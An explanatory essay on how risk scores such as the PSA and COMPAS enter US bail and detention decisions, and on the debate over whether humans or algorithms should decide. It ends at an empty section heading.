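# Human review of algorithmic decisions, and whether algorithms should decide who is detained

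## How a risk score enters a detention decision

In human review of algorithmic decisions, a formula or computer program proposes an outcome and a person approves or changes it. Courts and agencies in the United States use versions of this process to decide who waits for trial in jail, whom immigration officers hold for deportation, and who leaves prison on parole. In most of these systems, the person deciding sees a risk score, a number that ranks people by their estimated chance of a future event, such as a missed court date or a new arrest. Officials usually promise that this person makes the final decision, whatever the score.

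Much of the evidence on how risk scores enter detention decisions comes from pretrial detention, the jailing of people who have been charged but not convicted. The law presumes them innocent, and the US Supreme Court has called detention before trial a "carefully limited exception" to liberty. Yet a judge must often decide within a day or two of the arrest whether to detain someone.

### The bail hearing

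In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner makes that decision. The commissioner is a judicial officer who hears cases on weekday afternoons in a courtroom attached to the jail. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, observed five sessions there, three from a seat beside the commissioner. Each session lasted 90 to 150 minutes and covered about 20 to 40 people. A hearing typically lasted three to seven minutes.

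The commissioner had the charges, a sworn police statement about the arrest, and a desktop computer for looking up past cases. A prosecutor spoke about the charges and the criminal record. A public defender responded with facts that helped the defendant, such as a job or family in the county. These often came from a one-page form that an assistant had filled in at the jail that morning. The defendant was in the room but usually did not speak to the court.

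The commissioner chose mainly between two kinds of bond. A signature bond, the equivalent of what most other places call release on own recognizance, lets the defendant leave on a promise to return, without depositing money. Cash bail requires a deposit first. The commissioner could also attach conditions, such as GPS monitoring, drug testing or an order to stay away from a victim. Wisconsin law had a procedure for holding someone without bond, but officials thought it too burdensome to use. A commissioner who did not want near-automatic release therefore set a cash amount, knowing that a high one might keep the person in jail until the case ended.

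In the Utah counties studied in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a judge made the first decision without a hearing or anyone speaking for either side. The judge logged into an online system, read the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and chose between release on own recognizance, low cash bail, high cash bail and remand, which means jail with no option to pay bail. By 2019, at least 22 states and the District of Columbia allowed courts to detain some people charged with serious crimes outright, according to the white paper *Pretrial Preventive Detention* (2020).

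A bail order doesn't always determine whether a defendant is detained. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that some defendants pay their cash bail and go home, while others receive a signature bond but stay in jail because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

### From nine facts to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is among the most widely used pretrial tools in the United States. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures funded it as an alternative to bail schedules, which set a bail amount for each charge. Arnold Ventures argues in *Public Safety Assessment* that these schedules make money a proxy for risk, so that dangerous people with savings are released while harmless people without savings stay in jail. Researchers built the tool from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions. Arizona,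 Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah adopted it statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an initiative that helps courts use the tool.

The tool works in two stages. First, a clerk or pretrial officer looks up the defendant's age and eight facts about the current charge and the criminal record. Software turns these nine facts into two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Pretrial misconduct means any of these outcomes. The software does not directly use race, gender or employment. This stage is the same everywhere.

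In the second stage, each jurisdiction uses a decision-making framework it has written itself to convert the scores into a recommendation. Depending on the jurisdiction, the options can include release, release with supervision, cash bail or detention.

Suppose the police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He already has one charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction, and one missed court date from last year. He has never served a jail or prison sentence. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) prohibits courts from scoring by hand, to avoid human error, but the arithmetic is easy to follow. The points below come from the same organisation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means the fact does not count towards that outcome.

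| Fact | His answer | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge already pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court in past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
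| Missed court before that | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | | **Score 4 of 6** | **Score 5 of 6** | **No flag** |

(For missed court and violent arrest, a prior conviction of either kind earns a single point, and a second kind adds nothing.)

His scores are 4 and 5. The recommendation a judge would see beside them depends on where the police arrested him. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) reports that Dane County's framework, at the time of its trial, recommended a signature bond if both scores were below 5 and cash bail otherwise. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) does not include cash bail. Its recommendations rise through levels of monitoring to "No Release Recommended". The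 matrices in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* and in the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* from the Superior Court of Calaveras County, in rural California, differ again. The last column of the next table shows the same man a year older, with nothing else changed. At 23 he loses the two points for youth, and his new-arrest score drops from 5 to 4.

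| Place | At 22 (scores 4 and 5) | At 23 (scores 4 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Cash bail | Signature bond |
| New Jersey | Release, with a call and a meeting every other week | Release, with a call and a meeting every month |
| New Orleans | Release, intensive supervision | Release, intensive supervision |
| Calaveras County | Release, level 2 of 3 | Release, level 1 of 3 |

So a birthday decides whether Dane County's recommendation asks him for money, and has no effect at all in New Orleans.

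Most risk tools now in use are short weighted checklists. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such tools in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most appear to rest on classical statistics rather than machine learning. The PSA's points seem to come from a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each fact shifts the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. COMPAS, a better-known commercial tool, also appears to be a weighted sum, though its maker publishes little about it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one deployed exception, a parole tool in Pennsylvania. Weighted checklists rank people better than chance, though far from perfectly.

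### Where value choices enter

A court can use data to estimate how often people with a given score miss their hearings, but not to determine how often is too often. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the general point that whether a 20% or a 45% chance of reoffending should count as "high risk" is a normative question, and that a lower threshold will classify more people who would not reoffend as high risk.

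Calaveras County's matrix prints a success rate beside each score. Our shoplifter's score of 4 for missed court corresponds to a 73% chance of appearing, and his 5 for new arrests to a 55% chance of staying arrest-free. Even at the top score for missed court, 65% of defendants appear. New Jersey's framework treats that same top score as grounds for a preliminary recommendation of no release. The county and the state disagree about how much risk justifies jail, and neither has made an arithmetical mistake.

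Officials also change the score thresholds. The New Jersey Attorney General lowered the score at which police should presumptively seek a complaint-warrant from 4 to 3. A complaint-warrant is a charging document that, unlike a summons, sends a person to jail to await a first decision. The stated reason for the change was consistency with the courts' framework, which already recommended monitoring at 3. The explanation included no new finding about people who score 3.

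Some recommendations do not depend on the scores. Several of the twelve steps in New Jersey's framework consider only the charge. New Jersey Courts (2022) told court staff that, after a 2022 statute, pretrial officers must recommend no release for specified gun offences. A defendant charged with one of these offences therefore gets the same recommendation whether their scores are the lowest possible or the highest. In Dane County, a violence flag or any of several serious violent charges also automatically produced a recommendation of cash bail. This was in tension with Wisconsin law, which limited the amount of bail to what was necessary to secure the defendant's appearance in court.

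The tool's own backers now reject much of this. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* calls the decision-making framework outdated and urges courts to replace it with a matrix that contains only conditions of release. It says the matrix should not include detention, money or automatic increases for serious charges, and should avoid red and orange because they can alarm judges about people who will mostly succeed. Courts can use the same national tool under different policies, and New Jersey's November 2024 framework still has red and orange cells, charge-based increases and recommendations against release.

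A risk score estimates what someone would do if released without intervention, not how bail or jail would change that. Imai and colleagues distinguish defendants who would commit no new offence with or without cash bail, those whom bail would keep from a new offence, those whom it would push into one, and those who would reoffend regardless. A high score doesn't show whether bail would restrain a defendant or have no effect. A judge who treats the score as a reason to intervene therefore assumes that intervention would work, which nobody has tested for that defendant.

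### Who decides, the person or the formula

Pretrial courts mostly use risk scores as advice. People often call this a human in the loop, meaning that an algorithm recommends and a person must act before the decision takes effect. That person is the reviewer, and a decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. Dane County's bail decisions worked this way. Jason Hanson, the commissioner who heard most of the cases, told Greiner and colleagues that he read the missed-court score first, then checked for a pending case, and then read the new-arrest score. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought was coarse, or to the final recommendation, which he suspected reflected a hurried debate about community standards. Still, he called the assessment "the best tool I have".

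In the same hearings, the framework's bail recommendation was only advisory, but its recommended supervision level took effect unless a person intervened. When the commissioner referred a defendant for supervision without specifying a level, the pretrial office applied the one the framework recommended. Commissioners rarely if ever specified a level, so in practice the framework determined it.

In an appeal arrangement, an algorithm makes the first decision and a person reviews only the cases that are appealed. Wisconsin's bail schedule for misdemeanours was similar, though it didn't use a computer. A statewide table set the bail amount. People who could pay it were released, and the rest went before a commissioner. How much protection this arrangement gives depends on who gets a review and how long they wait in jail for it.

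Under full automation, the algorithm decides alone. In bail research this is mostly hypothetical. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only estimate how the PSA's recommendations would have performed as final decisions, because no defendant's case in their trial was decided by the PSA alone.

A judge who formally makes the decision may still approve recommendations as a matter of routine. This is rubber-stamping, and the result is hard to tell from full automation. Meaningful human review requires a reviewer with the authority, information, time and competence to reach a different result. Dane County's commissioner plainly had the authority, but time was more limited, and the lawyers who might have challenged the printout ordinarily received it only minutes before the session began.

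### Three ways to go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking the available evidence. For example, a judge might see no violence flag and so skim past a police statement describing threats with a knife.

A false positive is a person flagged as risky who would not have done what the score predicted, such as a defendant jailed as a likely no-show who would have come to every hearing. If the Calaveras figures held elsewhere, a rule that detained everyone with the top missed-court score would produce roughly two false positives for every defendant it correctly identified.

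However, nobody could identify which two. This is the selective labels problem. We see how released people behave, but never how detained people would have behaved if released. If a judge jails our shoplifter until trial, we can't learn whether he would have come to court. Cash bail creates a similar gap even when the defendant pays. In the Dane County data that Ben-Michael and colleagues used in 2021, 1,410 first-arrest cases ended in a signature bond and 481 in cash bail, and no one can observe what would have happened in those 481 cases under a signature bond.

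A mistaken release can show up as a new arrest, but a mistaken detention leaves no trace because no one can observe what the person would have done if released. This gap also affects any tool that learns from court records, since past judges' decisions determined whose behaviour was recorded. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compares five ways of handling the missing outcomes in Pennsylvania bail data and warns that building on such records can introduce bias and create feedback loops.

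### Four positions

People who accept all of the above still disagree about what courts should do. Some hold that a person must decide, because a defendant is owed a judgment about his own case from someone who can answer for it. Others want courts to give the algorithm more weight, because judges predict less accurately than a simple formula and make decisions worse when they override it. A third group thinks human review makes a flawed tool look acceptable while failing to catch its errors. Still others argue that courts should not use risk scores in detention decisions, whoever reviews them. Those who think the judge's review adds nothing could favour removing either the judge or the score.

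## The case that a person must decide

In 1978 France barred courts from judging anyone's conduct on the basis of an automated profile. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, now gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. These rules give little explanation of why a person must decide. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the University of Chicago law professor Huq (2020) found almost no record of the concerns behind the 1995 forerunner of Article 22.

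Judges, lawyers and philosophers have offered their own reasons for keeping the judge. These can be divided into reasons that would fail if a bail formula turned out to make fewer mistakes than the judges it advises, and reasons that would still hold.

### Arguments that people decide better

The PSA counts our shoplifter's missed court date but not the reason for it. If he missed it because he was in hospital, he gets the same points as someone who left the state to avoid trial. His public defender can explain this to the commissioner in one sentence, and a commissioner who believes her can take it into account. She can also mention a new job, or a sister who has promised to drive him to court, which the PSA leaves out too. When California proposed replacing money bail with a risk tool, a state judge made a broader version of this argument, warning that technology could not replace the knowledge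 and experience of judges and lawyers.

Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that shows the harm an automated decision can do when no one checks it. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check that gathered data from the web and wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when someone took the trouble to look into the result.

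Taylor's case shows that a person can catch a machine's mistake, but not how often reviewers do so or how many new mistakes they make. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, gives an example of where a person might help: a welfare system should refer cases outside its criteria, such as undocumented hardship, to an official. But the Supervisor also warns that adding a person does not in itself improve outcomes, and that the person needs enough time and a usable interface to intervene.

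People also disagree about what makes one decision better than another. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the common argument that people decide so badly that a machine would be an improvement. They think this comparison leaves out the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. For example, a judge setting bail for a single mother may want to consider what a week in jail would do to her children. A formula could predict missed hearings more accurately than the judge and still give no weight to the children.

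### Arguments that hold even if people decide worse

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) find it plausible that people catch errors machines miss, but expect this to become a weaker argument for human review as technology improves. Anyone who thinks a person should decide however capable machines become needs a reason that doesn't depend on accuracy.

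The state arguably owes an explanation to anyone it locks up. If a judge tells a defendant she is setting bail because he missed court in March, he can dispute the fact or its importance. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom Huq quotes, describes giving reasons as "a way of opening a conversation rather than forestalling one".

A simple checklist meets part of this standard fairly well. Software can print the PSA's arithmetic line by line, and many judges explain their decisions in less detail. But a reader still can't tell from the arithmetic why those nine facts should count, or why a 5 should lead to cash bail when a 4 does not. If the formula decides, nobody in the courtroom has to defend those choices, whereas a judge who decides must defend them, and an appeal court can reverse her.

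This argument requires the person to do the reasoning as well as sign the order. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses a Nevada plan that would separate these tasks. An AI tool would read the transcript and evidence from an unemployment-benefits appeal and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would then sign or revise. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. The agency would investigate only when the referee's ruling differed from the tool's recommendation. A named person would still answer for every decision, but she would have little time to form her own reasons.

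People can avoid responsibility for a decision by relying on an algorithm or by blaming its human reviewer. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk tools such as COMPAS particularly reliable but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. The EDPS warns that an agency can also point to its human reviewer to deflect blame for a bad system.

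Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that reviewers have a duty to use their own judgment when the stakes are high. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, though he isn't confident. A scoring system labels her high-risk. He knows its data underrepresent gig workers, yet he defers to it because it has usually been accurate. If the label proves wrong, they say, his decision was biased, since he had good reason not to trust the system in this case. They think such deference compromises his duty to others and his autonomy.

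They allow that deference can be rational when a system is far more reliable than people and people can't check its output. That exception could matter a great deal for bail, because a judge can check the PSA's nine facts against the file but never learns whether its prediction about someone she detained was right. Her duty to trust her own judgment over the score therefore depends partly on how accurate each is, so this argument isn't wholly independent of the earlier ones.

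American courts generally understand due process to require notice and some kind of hearing. Even Huq, who opposes a general right to a human decision, says it is arguably difficult to make sense of a hearing without a person who listens or reads what the parties submit. Hearings may also encourage obedience, since research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people are more willing to obey officials who they think treated them fairly. Other researchers have since challenged this evidence.

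Other defences of the hearing apply even when it doesn't affect the decision. Some legal scholars think that refusing people the chance to explain themselves denies their self-worth. Others think citizens owe the law allegiance only if they can take part as equals.

However, many bail courts don't meet this standard even when a person decides. Defendants in Dane County usually stayed silent, and judges in the Utah counties made their first decisions without a hearing. An objection that algorithms can't listen would also apply to those Utah decisions.

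Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's own argument is about democratic equality. They think that people who make decisions should also be subject to them, so that the judge and the defendant could in principle swap roles, which they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts someone knows that a jury could one day try her. This gives her judgment a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes the verdict an act of self-rule. They joke that courts will be ready for robot judges when they have robot defendants. Their point is that a machine will never face trial itself.

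The argument is not that role-reversibility makes jurors more accurate. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle.

*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role-reversibility is a means to further ends. It may be necessary when people judge one another, but AI judges might achieve the same ends without it. For example, if role-reversibility is partly meant to stop judges from favouring their own social class, an AI judge, which has no class, might not need it, provided its designers had not built in the same favouritism.

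Bail fits Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument less well than their main example, the criminal jury. Jurors are ordinary citizens who go home after the trial, while a bail commissioner is a professional who may hear 40 cases in an afternoon. The police could arrest him too, but he probably has little reason to expect it.

If judges do turn out to be less accurate than the formula, all these arguments would have courts jail some people whom it would have correctly released, so that everyone could have a hearing and a human judge. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez openly accept that consequence, though a defendant who spends two months in jail because of a judge's mistake may not. They would keep certain decisions in human hands even if machines became superior by every utilitarian measure.

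### Huq's objection

Huq concludes that none of these arguments justifies a general right to a human decision. He would not let machines make moral judgments, or predictions for which officials lack good data or a sound measure of the outcome. But he includes bail among the high-volume predictions that machines could plausibly make.

He begins with accuracy. The law entitles people to a process that keeps errors acceptably rare, not to a correct decision. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, accepting that they will sometimes convict an innocent person. So the question about Catherine Taylor is whether the system that screened her was flawed, not whether it made a mistake in her case. If reviewers introduce more mistakes than they correct, the people review is supposed to protect are worse off overall.

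Huq thinks this has happened before, with the federal sentencing guidelines, which worked like a very simple algorithm until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. He acknowledges that disparity alone doesn't prove a system is flawed. Still, it's hard to see why a defendant's sentence should depend more on which judge he gets.

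He thinks reviewing only the cases in which someone complains would not solve the problem. He imagines an Elizabeth Taylor, whom the system was right to turn down. She can appeal just as Catherine can, and the reviewer has no easy way to tell them apart. Wealth, education and social class may be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case. Mistakes in the appellant's favour also have victims, since wrongly reversing a detention in a bail case can lead to a serious violent crime.

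If a tool leaves out something important, Huq would rather fix the tool than correct individual cases. On this approach, a court that cares why people miss hearings should start recording the reasons and add them to the formula. That would help every defendant, including those whose lawyers forget to ask why they missed a hearing. Correcting cases one at a time could delay that change.

Huq also doubts that people treat defendants with more dignity than machines do. A powerful stranger may judge a defendant in minutes, discuss his failings in public, and simply dislike him. An impersonal process would spare him that. Officials already make many decisions without giving reasons, from street stops to the Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals. The people who design an algorithm do have reasons, but they settle them in advance, when they choose its data and its goal. Huq also argues that mercy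 is by definition something nobody has a right to.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a human one. By this he means that the tool should not rely on flawed training data, should meet ordinary industry standards, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. He admits that the last three need much more work. This is broader than calibration in statistics, which means that scores match observed rates, so that about 30% of people given a 30% risk do the thing predicted. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports the general idea and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade with time.

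### Replies to Huq

Huq's own limits on machines may rule out more of their use in bail decisions than he acknowledges. Deciding how much risk justifies jail is a moral question, and Huq says machines shouldn't make moral judgments. He could answer that people should set the threshold in advance and apply it to everyone, much as New Jersey's framework does for recommendations. That answer works only if a general rule can capture everything that matters morally about jailing a particular person, which it wouldn't if the single mother's children should count and the rule didn't mention them.

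The dignity argument also needs better evidence. Huq supports his version by citing users of a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and people who prefer dating algorithms to matchmaking relatives. These people chose to use the software, but a man in jail did not choose the algorithm that keeps him there and may feel differently about it. Huq calls his examples suggestive rather than conclusive, and he concedes in a footnote that he may have no complete response to the claim that the state's legitimacy depends on personal participation.

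He and his critics partly address different questions about mercy. A defendant can have no right to mercy and still have a right to a judge who can show it, just as many people have a right to bring an appeal but nobody has a right to win one. This reply holds only if Henderson and Brennan-Marquez are right that mercy can't be automated. It also doesn't show how often busy bail judges are merciful.

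Others object to Huq's preference for fixing systems over reviewing cases. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for both general oversight and an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. The two can support each other. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help diagnose system-wide problems, and a defendant who knows why he missed court is well placed to point out that the tool doesn't account for the reason.

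Recent legal work has moved further from requiring a person to make each decision. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed on every ground offered for it, from accuracy to dignity. His remedy, which differs from Huq's, is for the law to foster human agency through additional or alternative mechanisms, since a human in the loop can no longer achieve this alone. For a bail defendant, that could mean receiving the score and the facts behind it early enough to correct a mistaken conviction record, rather than minutes before the session, as in Dane County.

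## The case for giving the algorithm more weight

Much of the argument over a right to a human decision depends on whether judges predict worse than a formula. People who want courts to give risk scores more weight believe judges do. They argue that judges treat similar defendants differently, release many of the people most likely to miss court or commit a new offence, and jail others who would have done neither. If so, a court that followed a good score more closely could jail fewer people without increasing crime.

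### How consistent judges are

Bail judges say they weigh many factors, such as the charges, the criminal record, work and local ties. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research suggesting that most of these matter little in practice. Ebbesen and Konecni (1975) concluded that judges setting bail relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of the judges. Dhami (2003) found the same pattern in data from two British courts.

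This research makes it harder to believe that judges take in everything a checklist leaves out. A judge who in practice looks at two facts isn't obviously better informed than a tool that uses nine. But very short rules can be surprisingly accurate, so evidence that judges simplify doesn't show that they choose badly.

Studies of asylum and immigration cases have also found extreme differences between judges who received their cases at random. Some judges tend to alternate their decisions, as though they had to balance a run of rulings one way with a ruling the other way.

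A strict judge and a lenient judge may agree about how risky each defendant is and disagree only about how much risk justifies jail. Better predictions would not remove that disagreement. To show that judges predict badly, researchers have to compare them with an algorithm that jails the same share of people.

### The New York simulation

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) made that comparison in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using records of arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) reanalyzed the same data in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* and counted 1,460,462 cases, of which 758,027 required a judge to decide on release. The others included cases that ended at the first hearing and cases in which the police had issued a ticket to appear in court.

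Judges in New York were supposed to base pretrial detention decisions on whether the defendant would come back to court. That makes comparing them with an algorithm fairer than it would be at sentencing, where judges also consider punishment and deterrence.

The researchers used gradient boosted trees, a machine-learning method that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by those before it, and combines them into a single prediction. The resulting model is far more complex than the PSA's table of points.

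To get around the selective labels problem, "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" relies on New York's nearly random assignment of cases among judges working the same courtroom and shift.

Suppose two judges see roughly the same mix of defendants, but the lenient one releases 90 of every 100 and the strict one releases 80. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 releases, use the algorithm to pick the ten riskiest, and count those ten as jailed. That leaves 80 people free, as many as the strict judge released. If fewer of these 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm made better choices. The comparison uses only the recorded behaviour of people who were released, so researchers don't have to guess how jailed people would have behaved.

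This method can only test the effect of jailing more people than the lenient judge did. An algorithm in real use would also release some people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, and there is no record of how they would have behaved if released. The researchers ran simulations for this group under several assumptions about what the judges might have noticed in court that the data left out.

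In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did. Alternatively, it could reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. A city could not have both results in full, but it could choose smaller reductions in both crime and jailing. "Crime" in these figures mainly means missing court, although the researchers report reductions in every category they examined, including violent crime.

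The judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from the whole range of risk, rather than mainly the riskiest.

This seems to be partly because judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They were most likely to release high-risk people when the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as high-risk when the charge was serious. Our shoplifter faces a petty charge but has an open case and has missed a hearing, so a judge who weighs the charge too heavily might underestimate his risk. She might also overestimate the risk of a 45-year-old with no record who faces a burglary charge.

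The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions rather than defendants' behavior. Following this model's predictions would have reduced crime more than the judges' own decisions did. The model reproduces the judges' usual habits but not their unexplained variation from case to case. If that variation had mostly reflected useful things the judges noticed in court, removing it should have made the results worse.

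All of this comes from a simulation. The algorithm never decided a real case, and the figures assume that a court would have followed it every time. New York's 2019 bail law also significantly changed when judges can set bail, and Rambachan and Ludwig leave open how far the findings apply to the new system.

### Whether the judges had other aims

A judge who appears to make worse predictions than an algorithm may be pursuing an aim that the algorithm doesn't account for. She might expect a man to miss court but release him anyway so that he can keep his job. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether some such aims could explain the algorithm's advantage. Their algorithm could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing, and the gains remained when they allowed for judges who cared about a defendant's employment or marriage.

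Rambachan and Ludwig tested the same objection more directly, by asking whether any plausible set of aims could justify a judge's decisions. They studied the 25 judges who had heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. Their test allows for a judge being more lenient with some groups, such as younger defendants or those not charged with a felony, and for her knowing things about each defendant that the records don't show.

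Suppose a judge releases some young defendants from a high-risk group, and half of them miss court. She also jails some young defendants of the same race from a low-risk group. The researchers can use the cases of more lenient judges to calculate that at most, say, 30% of these detainees would have missed court. Releasing the first group implies that she tolerates a risk of at least 50%, but jailing the second implies that she won't tolerate 30%. Private information can't reconcile the two decisions if she cares only about missed hearings, race and age.

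At least five of the 25 judges (20%) made systematic mistakes by this test. They treated people with low and high predicted risk too much alike. Replacing these judges' decisions with a statistical rule did at least as well as leaving them in place, under a range of views about how many missed hearings must be prevented to justify detaining one person. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that when the rule replaced every judge, the result depended on which of those views one held.

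The test could still count a merciful release as a bad prediction. A single mother may struggle to get to court because she has no childcare, and a judge may release her for her children's sake. The data don't include family circumstances, so her release could look like a failure to notice her risk. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that such circumstances, which increase both the risk of releasing someone and the harm of jailing them, would threaten their conclusions.

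Their result also gives little support for overruling judges in general. The other judges may have made mistakes that the test missed, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some judges outperform algorithmic recommendations.

### How well the tools in use predict

The model in the New York simulation was built for research, and courts mostly use simpler tools. In *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed the published research on six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure called the area under the curve (AUC).

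The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. So the pretrial tools put such a pair in the right order between 64 and 73 times in 100, ignoring ties. Studies of more than 500 people have found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools.

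The AUC measures only the order of the scores. If a tool halved everyone's estimated risk, its AUC would stay the same, even though a judge relying on the estimates would think defendants much safer than they were. Very few validation studies check whether predicted rates match observed ones. Many studies also measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, which leave out unreported crime and depend partly on how many police officers an area has. Data on missed hearings are more reliable.

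A decent AUC also doesn't show that a tool is better than a judge, because judges don't give defendants scores that researchers could rank. Comparisons with actual decisions are less encouraging than the New York simulation. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA's recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions when the two differed. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated what would have happened if Virginia judges had always followed a sentencing tool, and their results suggest that incarceration would have fallen but reoffending would have risen slightly.

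The thresholds may explain some of this difference. Kleinberg and colleagues could set their algorithm to jail exactly as many people as the judges did, while Dane County's framework had a fixed threshold for cash bail, regardless of how many people it affected. A county with an overly harsh framework could keep the scores and raise the threshold.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that courts would do better by replacing their checklists with machine learning. They suggest that machine learning has less to offer when a tool uses only a few simple facts about each person, as most risk tools do.

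### Untrained people against COMPAS

A well-known experiment cast doubt on whether these tools beat human judgment. Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier offences as an adult and as a juvenile. The participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

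Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, thought the design had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants saw only a few highly relevant facts and learned after each prediction whether it was right. Almost half of the defendants were arrested again, so participants weren't predicting a rare outcome. A bail judge, by contrast, sees useful and useless information mixed together and learns the result much later, if at all.

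Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and told only some of them the results as they went along. They also had participants predict arrests for violent crime, which are much rarer. The table shows how often the predictions for the Broward County defendants were right.

| Prediction | Share with a new arrest | People told the results | People not told | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
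| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| New violent arrest | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% |

Anyone who predicted that no defendant would be violent would also have been right 89% of the time, so COMPAS's result in the second row is less impressive than it looks. The poor performance of people without feedback is more interesting. They greatly overestimated the risk of violence, even though the researchers repeatedly told them how rare it was.

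Ranking people by risk is a better test when the outcome is rare. For this test, the researchers also used records from the LSI-R, a longer risk questionnaire common in sentencing and probation. Some participants saw the usual five facts, while others saw ten more, including education, work and drug use. In one group of offenders, 9% later went back to prison. When participants had all 15 facts, the half of the group they considered riskiest contained 58% of the people who went back, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The half with the highest LSI-R risk scores contained 74%, and the half ranked riskiest by the researchers' own statistical model contained 80%.

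With only five facts, people had ranked offenders about as well as the tools did. The extra facts improved the statistical model's rankings but barely improved people's. This matters for the argument that a judge should decide because she knows more about the defendant, since the extra knowledge helps only if she can use it well.

The experiment is a good answer to Dressel and Farid, but it is weaker evidence about judges. The participants were members of the public reading written descriptions, and all the additional facts were relevant to risk. A real hearing includes more distractions, which would probably make a judge's predictions worse. It can also bring out facts that were in none of the descriptions, such as why a defendant missed his last court date.

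### What proponents ask for

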